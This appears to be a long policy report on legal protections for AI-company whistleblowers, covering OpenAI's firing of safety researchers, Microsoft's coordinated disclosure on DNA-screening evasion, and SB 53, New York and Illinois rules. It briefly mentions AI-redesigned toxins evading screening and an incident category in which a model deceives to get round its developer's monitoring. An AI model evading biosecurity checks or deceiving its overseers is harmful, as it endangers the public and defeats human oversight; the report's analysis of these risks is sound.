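On October 8, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a joint letter to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They also urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI publicly defended its decision to fire them the next day.

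Press reports add a few details, but they don't resolve the dispute. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. People can use that setting to hide a leak, but many use it simply for privacy. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company could have good security reasons to protect such information even from a well-meaning outsider. But Korbak's role required him to share some information with METR, so to judge the dispute, one would have to know exactly what he sent and what his managers had approved.

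Soon after the dismissals, Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he had no firm opinion on them, for much the same reason. He thought no law protected sharing information with a private safety group, and that probably no law should.

The dismissals could make other staff more cautious whichever account is right. OpenAI had invited outside evaluators, so some employees had to talk to them. If employees can't tell which conversations the company permits, their safest course is to share very little. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing clearer rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, without revealing anything about the three individuals.

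### A warning that led to a repair

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft began examining whether AI could help someone evade DNA-synthesis screening. Using publicly available biological design tools, they found that some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could pass. They worked entirely on computers and never made the toxins.

The researchers then followed a cybersecurity practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it and delays publication until they have had time to do so. They told the US government, DNA suppliers and the makers of the screening software in confidence, and over the following months worked with several of these organisations to develop and test improvements. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative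 protein design tools*. By then, suppliers were using repaired software.

The published paper left out the most sensitive data and code. Scientists who need them can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that reviews who is asking and why. Other researchers can therefore examine the work, and the authors don't have to publish a guide to evading the checks.

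Even after the repair, the software missed, on average, about 3% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. Newer models may also find new ways to evade it, and GPT-6.2 Astra's result on SecureBio's screening-evasion test suggests that the software will need further repairs.

Several things made this warning easier to act on than those at OpenAI. The researchers could demonstrate the flaw, and the software makers could measure whether a change had fixed it. Microsoft supported the work, so nobody had to defy an employer. The repair didn't require any AI company to delay a launch or withdraw a product. No one could have recalled the design tools anyway, so the researchers strengthened a later barrier.

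Even a precise warning can meet resistance. Independent security researchers told The New York Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI staff's internal messages and users' chat logs, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI says it acts immediately when outside researchers report a vulnerability.

### Biological uplift

None of the employees described here warned that a released model gives biological uplift. The closest case is the outside researcher who tested an unnamed company's chatbot and considered the company's changes to it insufficient. SecureBio's report on evading DNA screening led OpenAI to supply an updated model, but this happened before launch, during testing that OpenAI had arranged.

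None of these cases closely matches that of the hypothetical biology evaluator. The two employees' emails are the best guide to how managers might respond when a warning threatens a launch date, and the Microsoft project is the best example of sharing hazardous evidence safely. But neither involved asking a company to restrict a model that customers were already paying for. That could be harder than delaying a launch, because the company would lose existing revenue and might have to admit that its earlier safety report was wrong.

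### Why the known cases are a biased sample

News reports mostly cover warnings that ended badly, because people have little reason to call a journalist about a problem that was quickly fixed. In a hypothetical example, employees give 100 warnings, and managers fix the problem in 80 cases and dismiss the other 20. Five of the dismissed warnings and one of the successful ones become public through resignations or leaks. A newspaper reader would see that five of the six known warnings were dismissed, and might conclude that companies dismiss about 83% of warnings when the true figure is 20%.

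The record can also be biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out people who notice a danger and say nothing. Those who depend on a visa or unsold shares have more reason than others to keep quiet. People who speak publicly may be unusually secure, or unusually convinced that disaster is near.

Hindsight also affects which warnings we hear about. The two employees' emails became news because a serious breach followed. Other employees may have sent similar emails about tests that went well, and we would need to count those to know how often such warnings turn out to be right.

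Most of these cases come from OpenAI. It may handle dissent worse than its rivals, journalists may have more sources there, or each public dispute may encourage other staff to come forward. Kokotajlo, who remains a critic, told The New York Times that OpenAI's safety controls were poor but that other AI companies were not much better.

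## Which warnings does American law protect?

American law gives insiders at AI companies no general right to report a danger. An insider's protection depends on the state, on her job, and often on whether her employer has broken a law. As of December 2026, New York protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a danger to the public, even if no one has broken a rule. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, only some safety staff at developers of very large models have that protection, and contractors don't have it.

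### General whistleblower law

Federal employees have fairly broad protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars agencies from punishing an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law.

Congress has protected private employees through separate laws for particular industries, such as aviation and the railways, and for particular kinds of wrongdoing, rather than through one general law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. No such law deals with AI. Sarbanes-Oxley might protect an employee if a listed developer told investors that a model was safe when it knew otherwise, but her warning would have to be about the deception of investors.

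California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for telling a government agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate about something she has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. LawAI points out that the section does not cover contractors or warnings about dangers that break no law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter had complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

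Employees may also sue under California's judge-made law, which forbids dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin (2025) argued in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this already gives the state's AI employees significant rights. That may be too optimistic when the danger is one that no law prohibits, because California courts expect the policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. Employees can also bring the claim only after they are dismissed, so it gives little reassurance to someone still deciding whether to speak.

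New York's general whistleblower law suits AI much better. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects a worker who reports an activity that she reasonably believes either breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (quoted in San Francisco Public Press). It sets no minimum number of victims, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. A worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger.

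In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) adds that the alert named no company or investigation. The invitation itself gives workers no legal protection, so if an employer worked out who had used the portal, the worker would have to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law.

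A company may also sue insiders for revealing its trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields any individual, including a contractor, who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report suspected lawbreaking. The act does not stop an employer from firing the person who made the report.

### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fills part of the gap in that state. It puts AI developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code and their employees' protections in the Labor Code. The two codes define some of the same terms differently, which matters a good deal for smaller models.

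Only a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of the law. LawAI describes broad and narrow readings of this definition. Under the Labor Code, critical safety incidents include an intrusion into a model's weights that leads to loss of property, so the definition arguably covers anyone who works on information security. On a narrow reading, it might cover only the safety team, or only the members of it who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

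A developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice at work, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or it can write to each covered employee every year and make sure that she acknowledges the letter. A company that chooses letters has to decide which employees it considers covered, so a letter, unlike a poster, would give an employee useful evidence of her status in a later dispute.

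The definition doesn't mention former employees or contractors. Earlier drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, but San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025 removed them. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is legally an employee, but she would have to make that argument after the company had punished her.

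SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. Staff who work on secret government projects could therefore have weaker protection than their colleagues, depending on contract terms that the public can't read.

### Which dangers count

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from her company's activities creates "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". SB 53 recognises three sources of catastrophic risk:

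- A model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- A model escapes the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's list covers biological misuse more broadly than hacking. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however large it is, but a human's use of a model to make a biological weapon does. The model's help must be "expert-level", a term SB 53 does not define. An employee could point out that models now outscore most virologists on troubleshooting questions. Her employer could reply that the largest public laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, although that trial tested what users achieved, not whether the advice was expert-level.

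The danger must also be large enough that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. LawAI calls the number unprecedented and observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not justify a report to the government. Serious injuries count too, however, so an outbreak that put 60 people in intensive care would be large enough.

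The figure of 50 refers to how many people the event could harm, not the average number of victims to expect. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The possible toll is far above 50, so the employee's case would depend on whether such a small chance is "material", a word that SB 53 does not define. A model that was certain to help someone poison 40 people would fall short of the threshold. The size threshold therefore excludes few of the biological dangers that worry people most. Probability is harder for an insider to establish, because there is so little published evidence on it.

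The single-incident rule could exclude more. If 30 people each used a model to carry out a separate poisoning that killed five people, 150 people would die, but no incident would pass the threshold. An epidemic that began with one release of a pathogen would presumably be one incident, although SB 53 doesn't define "incident" either.

There is also an exception for information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). Managers could use it to argue that a chatbot had only repeated a textbook. An employee could answer that no textbook explains why a particular experiment failed. A company cannot argue that a rival's chatbot gives the same information, because that is a foundation model too. A trial like the one for Beam, which compared the new model with Kimi K3, might therefore reassure a developer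 about the added risk of its launch without defeating an employee's claim to protection.

SB 53 can protect a covered employee who reports a risk before any harm has occurred, although a comparison table in San Francisco Public Press listed such warnings as unprotected. Most kinds of critical safety incident listed in the law do require harm, but the employee provisions use that list only to determine who counts as a covered employee. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the same outlet that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage would follow. SB 53 doesn't require proof, but Rosenberg is right that an employee would struggle to estimate the damage, and LawAI also fears that the threshold will deter people from reporting.

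### Who may receive the warning

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin found it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It must mean California's, because SB 53 requires the same official to send the state legislature an annual report on employees' warnings. A warning to the federal Attorney General would be protected anyway, since that official is a federal authority. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

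SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists, customers or private evaluators such as METR. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect a public warning even when people are in imminent danger. A covered employee also can't rely on the law for protection when reporting a danger to California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their incident reports there.

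SB 53 bars a developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from warning the people on the list, so a confidentiality agreement can't stop her from calling the Attorney General. But the law does not prevent a company from enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against someone who criticises it in a newspaper.

Members of the public can't obtain her report through a public-records request. But the Attorney General may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and LawAI found no requirement that the office keep her identity confidential when it receives the report. On a small safety team, the details of a test might identify her even if the report left out her name.

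### Belief, proof and remedies

A covered employee need not be right, but she needs reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI describes this standard as friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with older California law. Luskin objects that SB 53 demands more than a good-faith concern. Both descriptions are accurate. "Reasonable cause" is a common standard, but it is unusually hard to meet here because of what the employee has to believe. She needs reasonable grounds to think that the help is expert-level, that the possible harm is large enough and that the risk is material. Test records showing the safeguards failing, together with the developer's own published assessment of what the model could do without them, would probably provide much of the support she needs.

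If a dispute reaches court, SB 53 shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer. Suppose a developer fires a covered employee three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General, and cites poor performance. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then meet a considerably higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Critical performance reviews from before her letter would help the company more than complaints made after it.

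This rule partly addresses Sayidali and colleagues' worry that almost nobody can prove retaliation. It might not have helped the OpenAI executive whose dismissal they describe. Her reported objections concerned a planned product and child safety, which are not catastrophic risks under SB 53, so to be protected she would have needed to believe that the company was breaking a law.

An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. The court must consider whether retaliation would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The employer cannot suspend the order merely by appealing. For an employee whose visa depends on her job, an early order to reinstate her could matter more than money awarded years later. The employer may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

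The financial remedies are less clear. SB 53 allows a court to award legal fees to an employee who wins, but Luskin notes that it doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which whistleblower laws typically list. LawAI expects a successful employee would receive damages, and SB 53 preserves remedies available under other laws. Luskin adds that companies can still require employees to take disputes to private arbitration. SB 53 also doesn't mention companies withholding equity, although a court could well treat that as retaliation.

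California's own penalty for retaliation is small. According to LawAI, the state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. SB 53 classes a frontier developer as "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a company with that much revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The prospect of a lawsuit and bad publicity probably deters such a company more than the fine does.

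### What other employees may report

Employees outside the safety group have narrower protection. Section 1102.5 protects them when they report a breach of SB 53, because it covers reports of illegal conduct and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection. Neither law protects them when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach.

The right to report a breach is more useful than it sounds, because SB 53 gives developers several duties that they can break:

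- A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- A large frontier developer must also follow its own published safety framework.

LawAI considers the rule on false statements an advance because it lets employees correct a company's public safety claims, at least by telling the government. However, the rule does not prohibit statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer honestly described a model as safe at launch, a contrary test result two months later would not make that description illegal. But if managers accepted the new result and then repeated the old claim to the public, an ordinary employee would have something to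 report.

A published framework can similarly give employees grounds for a report. If a large frontier developer has promised to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability, and then doesn't, any employee can report the failure. Employees have less to report when the company's promises are vague.

### Arguments for a narrow law

Supporters of the narrow definition argue that it produces better reports. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably best placed to assess catastrophic risks. An engineer from another team might see one alarming answer without knowing that a later filter blocks it. An agency with few specialists could waste time on such reports and miss better ones.

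Companies also worried about their secrets and reputations. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them would use it unfairly against their employers. He said his group wanted to balance public safety against the labs' concern about trade secrets.

The argument about expertise has some merit, but it doesn't justify leaving out contractors and outside evaluators. Developers often hire them to run safety tests, so they can be among the best-informed people. The reasonable cause requirement already gives little protection to someone who has misunderstood a single answer. As for secrecy, SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and keeps employees' reports out of public records. Adding contractors to the law would not give them a right to speak to the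 press.

### The computing threshold

SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). Lawmakers use computing power as a rough sign of capability partly because a company can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model.

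Training compute has become a poor guide to which models are the most capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so it is comparable with the count in SB 53.

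Anthropic's employees may still be protected. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the company's models, and a commenter on backslashN's post thought that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. One such model would be enough, because SB 53 classifies companies rather than individual models. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, but Anthropic may well be another.

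The difference between the two codes matters once a company is a frontier developer. The Labor Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of a "foundation model", which is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It sets no minimum amount of computing for the model. The Business and Professions Code, which sets out the developer's duties, refers instead to a "frontier model".

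| Model | May a covered employee report a catastrophic risk? | Do the developer's duties apply, so that any employee may report a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model above 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller general-purpose model from a frontier developer | Yes | Mostly no |
| Specialised biological design tool from a frontier developer | Probably not | No |
| Any model from a company that has never begun training above 10^26 operations | Not under SB 53 | No |

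The 10^26-operation threshold affects an ordinary employee much more than a safety employee at the same company. If a Claude model used fewer operations than that, but Anthropic is a frontier developer because of another model, a covered safety employee could still warn the Attorney General about the smaller model. A colleague outside the safety group would usually have no breach to report, because the duty to publish a transparency report and the ban on misleading statements concern frontier models.

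Biological design tools fall outside SB 53, partly because they usually take far less computing to train than large chatbots. EvolutionaryScale estimated that training its protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the law's threshold. A tool trained only on biological data to design biological molecules is also probably too specialised to be a foundation model, so using more computing would not bring it under the law. However, SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model did not materially contribute, so the harm could still count if a general-purpose chatbot helped a user choose targets and run a design tool.

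SB 53 may also not cover companies that adapt other people's models. The law counts the original training run towards a model's size, but its definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that downloads a large open-weight model and retrains it lightly uses little computing power of its own, so it probably falls outside the definition, even if it has removed the model's safeguards.

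Employees may not know which side of the threshold their company is on, because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. According to the same article, McCandlish said that a rule based on 10^26 operations alone can miss capable models, and that it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. SB 53 might not have required the breach to be reported anyway, since most kinds of critical safety incident require death or injury. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations.

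David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's figures for most Claude models. His point about cost applies more to audits and paperwork than to whistleblowing, since a small company can refrain from punishing an employee at almost no cost. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, and consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

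### New York and Illinois from January 2027

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027 and copies much of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold. It contains no protection for employees but leaves existing legal rights and remedies intact, so workers in New York will continue to rely on section 740.

Workers lose little by this, because section 740 applies to AI developers of any size and covers dangers that would fall below SB 53's threshold. The RAISE Act also gives workers more legal violations to report, because it requires companies to publish safety frameworks and disclose incidents. Employees can't sue a developer for breaking the RAISE Act, but they can sue under section 740 if the developer retaliates against them for reporting a violation.

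Illinois has followed California more closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Its definition of a covered employee is almost identical to California's. It improves on California's law by also letting employees report a catastrophic risk to the state's emergency management agency, which receives the companies' incident reports.

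In other respects, SB 315 gives employees less than SB 53. Its whistleblower section does not shift the burden of proof, provide for legal fees or set a special procedure for temporary orders. It also defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models, so it would not protect a safety employee who warned about a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even at a company that had trained larger ones. The clause that keeps employees' warnings out of public records cites the wrong section of the Act. A court would probably correct the mistake, but a nervous employee might not want to rely on that.

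Some of the Act's duties also start late. Large frontier developers don't need a safety framework until January 1, 2028, so before then an employee can't report a company under the Act for ignoring one.

Illinois's general Whistleblower Act makes up for much of this. Since January 2025 it has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 keeps that law in place and amends it to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a developer has broken the new Act, according to BillTrack50's summary. An employee outside the safety group may therefore be better protected by the general law than by the one written for AI. A separate Illinois bill, HB 3506, defined "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks, but SB 315 did not adopt that definition.

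### The hypothetical evaluator

The biology evaluator believes a hosted model gives expert-level help with a dangerous biological agent, but her managers disagree and the developer has not clearly broken any law. If the developer is a frontier developer, her protection in December 2026 depends on her job and where she works.

| The evaluator's position | If she works in California | If she works in New York |
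|---|---|---|
| Safety employee of the developer | SB 53 protects a reasonable warning about the danger | Section 740 protects it |
| Another employee of the developer | Protected only if she reasonably suspects a breach of the law | Section 740 protects it |
| Individual contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee | Section 740 protects it |
| Employee of an outside testing company | Not protected against the developer | Doubtful |

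SB 53 already covered her as a safety employee in California when she told her managers, provided that she had reasonable cause for her belief. Her managers' disagreement would not by itself make that belief unreasonable, and she may tell the Attorney General without waiting for them to agree. If the company later fired her, she would need to explain why the model's help was expert-level, why she couldn't find similar help outside AI models, and why the possible harm was large enough. If her employer had never begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations, however, she would have to rely on section 1102.5, which would protect her only if she suspected a breach of the law.

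Now suppose she is a software engineer who found the same result while fixing the testing system. SB 53 would probably not cover her warning about the danger, although she could argue that her work helps to manage the risk. She would be better protected if the company later ignored a promise in its framework or made a public claim that its own tests contradicted. If she worked in New York, she would not have to wait for the company to do anything wrong. Her employer might still argue that possible misuse by unknown people is not a "specific" danger. Courts have had little opportunity to consider that question in cases involving AI.

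She would take the greatest risk as an individual contractor in California. The developer could end her contract because she had warned the Attorney General, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would normally give her a claim. Her position would be little better if she worked for an outside testing company, because the developer could stop hiring the firm. Even section 740 might not help her then, since it concerns dangers created by a worker's own employer, and her employer only tested the model.

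## What must a company do when it is warned about a model already in use?

Under California law, a large AI developer must let its safety staff raise a warning anonymously, give them monthly updates on its response, and show the warning to its officers and directors. No American state law requires the company to change a model just because the warning is right, and the company usually does not have to tell the state until somebody has been hurt. The strongest legal pressure is indirect and comes from the promises and safety claims the company has published.

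### The anonymous channel

SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every large frontier developer to run "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous warnings. A covered employee may use it if she believes in good faith that the company is creating a substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or is breaking SB 53's rules for developers. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It therefore needs a way to reply to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a numbered case on an outside firm's website. At least once a quarter, it must share the warnings and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

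LawAI thinks these updates are valuable because directors learn what worries their staff, and an employee who gets a poor answer knows that it may be time to go outside the company. But LawAI also warns that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, while she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but weak case could therefore lose her protection if someone worked out who she was.

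SB 53 mentions the company's "investigation" but sets no standard or deadline for it and does not require the company to act on the result. A company could apparently comply by writing every month that it had looked at the evidence and decided to take no action. A warning that arrived just after one quarterly update might also not reach the directors for almost three months, while customers kept using the model.

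The channel's main benefit is taking a dispute past the managers responsible for the launch date. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring got a reply and lost the argument. With a channel like this, the directors would have seen both the warning and the reply within a quarter. Directors who have received a written warning can't easily say later that they knew nothing. Shareholders of a Delaware corporation can sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious lawbreaking, although they rarely win.

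### When the company must tell the state

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
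4. A frontier model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty covers only events that are already critical safety incidents, so it does not create a general duty to give early warning. LawAI points out that some harm will therefore usually have happened before the 24 hours begin, except in cases of deception.

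Suppose the biology evaluator's managers fully accept her finding and now know that a model on public sale gives expert-level help with a dangerous biological agent. The company still has nothing to report, because nobody has stolen the weights or lost control of the model, the model has deceived no one, and no one has been hurt. It would probably have nothing to report even if police arrested a customer who had made a toxin with the model's help but had not yet used it.

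The law requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to seriously undermine the developer's monitoring, even if no one is hurt, but not one that openly explains how to make a weapon. The evaluator's finding might become reportable if she could show that the model had deliberately hidden its ability to get past the developer's controls, but that would be much harder to prove than the ability itself.

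The legislature's opening findings in SB 53 describe incident reports as a way for government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Yet for biological capabilities, the definitions that follow mostly require the state to wait for casualties, which is odd given that aim.

SB 53 also gives the state more regular information about models used in-house than about released ones. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. For a released model, it must publish its risk assessments at launch and again if it deploys a substantially modified version, but a worse result in a later test does not by itself require an update. For models trained with less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents.

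Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad duty in the United States to disclose alarming capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Federal law requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but this rule doesn't cover the evaluator's finding, which involves no break-in.

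### New York and Illinois

From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will give developers much less time to report incidents. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets out New York's rule, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
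| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| Anonymous internal channel for large developers | Required | Not required | Required |
| Must a company report a dangerous biological capability that has harmed nobody? | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |

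In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts once a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't postpone it by prolonging its own inquiry. California's deadline starts at the "discovery" of an incident, which gives a company more room to argue that it was still investigating.

Faster reporting does not help the evaluator, however, because all three states use the same four kinds of incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) lists those for New York.

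The version of the RAISE Act that New York lawmakers first passed in 2025 was much broader. It required large developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours. According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, this included a critical failure of technical controls, or malicious use of a model's weights, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The evaluator's discovery that the safeguards no longer worked would probably have qualified. This version also banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature later repealed this version and replaced it with the present text, according to an amending bill from the New York State Senate.

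Users often find ways past safeguards, so under the broader definition companies might have reported every serious failure as a precaution, leaving a small office to sort through the reports. But requiring demonstrable evidence would have excluded many trivial cases, and a company that tests its models properly has to separate serious failures from trivial ones anyway. A harm-based definition is easier to apply, but it is of little use against a danger such as an epidemic, which could already have begun by the time the first person is harmed.

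### How a warning can make an old promise binding

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A warning can change whether a statement is reasonable. If the evaluator's managers accepted that reworded requests could get past the model's filters, and the company then repeated its launch-day claim that the filters worked, the company would probably be breaking the law.

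If the managers had rejected her finding, a court would want to know why. The company would be in a better position if it had analyzed her test in writing than if it had left her report unread in someone's inbox.

The false-statement rule therefore gives a company a reason to assess a warning before making another statement about safety, which is about as close as SB 53 comes to requiring follow-up. But the rule covers only what companies say. It is unclear whether leaving an old claim on a website after a warning counts as making a false statement, and a company that says nothing more about its filters may avoid breaking the rule.

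The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue companies for deceptive claims. Merken and Scarcella note that these could include hiding known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. This authority comes from consumer-protection law, so it doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model.

A large frontier developer must also follow the safety framework that it publishes. If the company has promised in its framework to reassess a released model when new evidence appears, ignoring a warning could put it in breach. But SB 53 doesn't require that promise. Companies must explain how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. For models already in use, the main requirement is to explain how they will respond to critical safety incidents, so the problem of waiting for harm remains.

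New York's version may lead companies to make firmer promises. New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), New York will also treat a company's failure to follow its own framework as a violation.

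Both states let companies rewrite their frameworks if they publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise it found inconvenient, although this would not excuse an earlier breach.

Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company has kept its word. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. An insider may be the only person who can compare what the company promised in its framework with what it did.

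### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published promises that go beyond these laws in some respects, but they emphasise different things.

The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, let staff report possible breaches anonymously to a designated officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to send complaints about that officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. If a model in use needed stronger safeguards than it had, the company would take interim measures and, if those were not enough, replace it with a less capable model. The evaluator would want to rely on a promise like this, but Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and in December 2025 it published a separate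 compliance framework to satisfy SB 53. To show a breach of SB 53, she would need to find the promise in the compliance framework in force at the time.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and recognises their right to go to government agencies. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI adds that employees may use this policy to report suspected breaches of the framework, and promises to investigate and correct those it substantiates. This promise helps most when the warning is about a broken rule. The evaluator has found a new danger but not necessarily a broken rule, so she would have to argue that the framework required OpenAI to act on her result.

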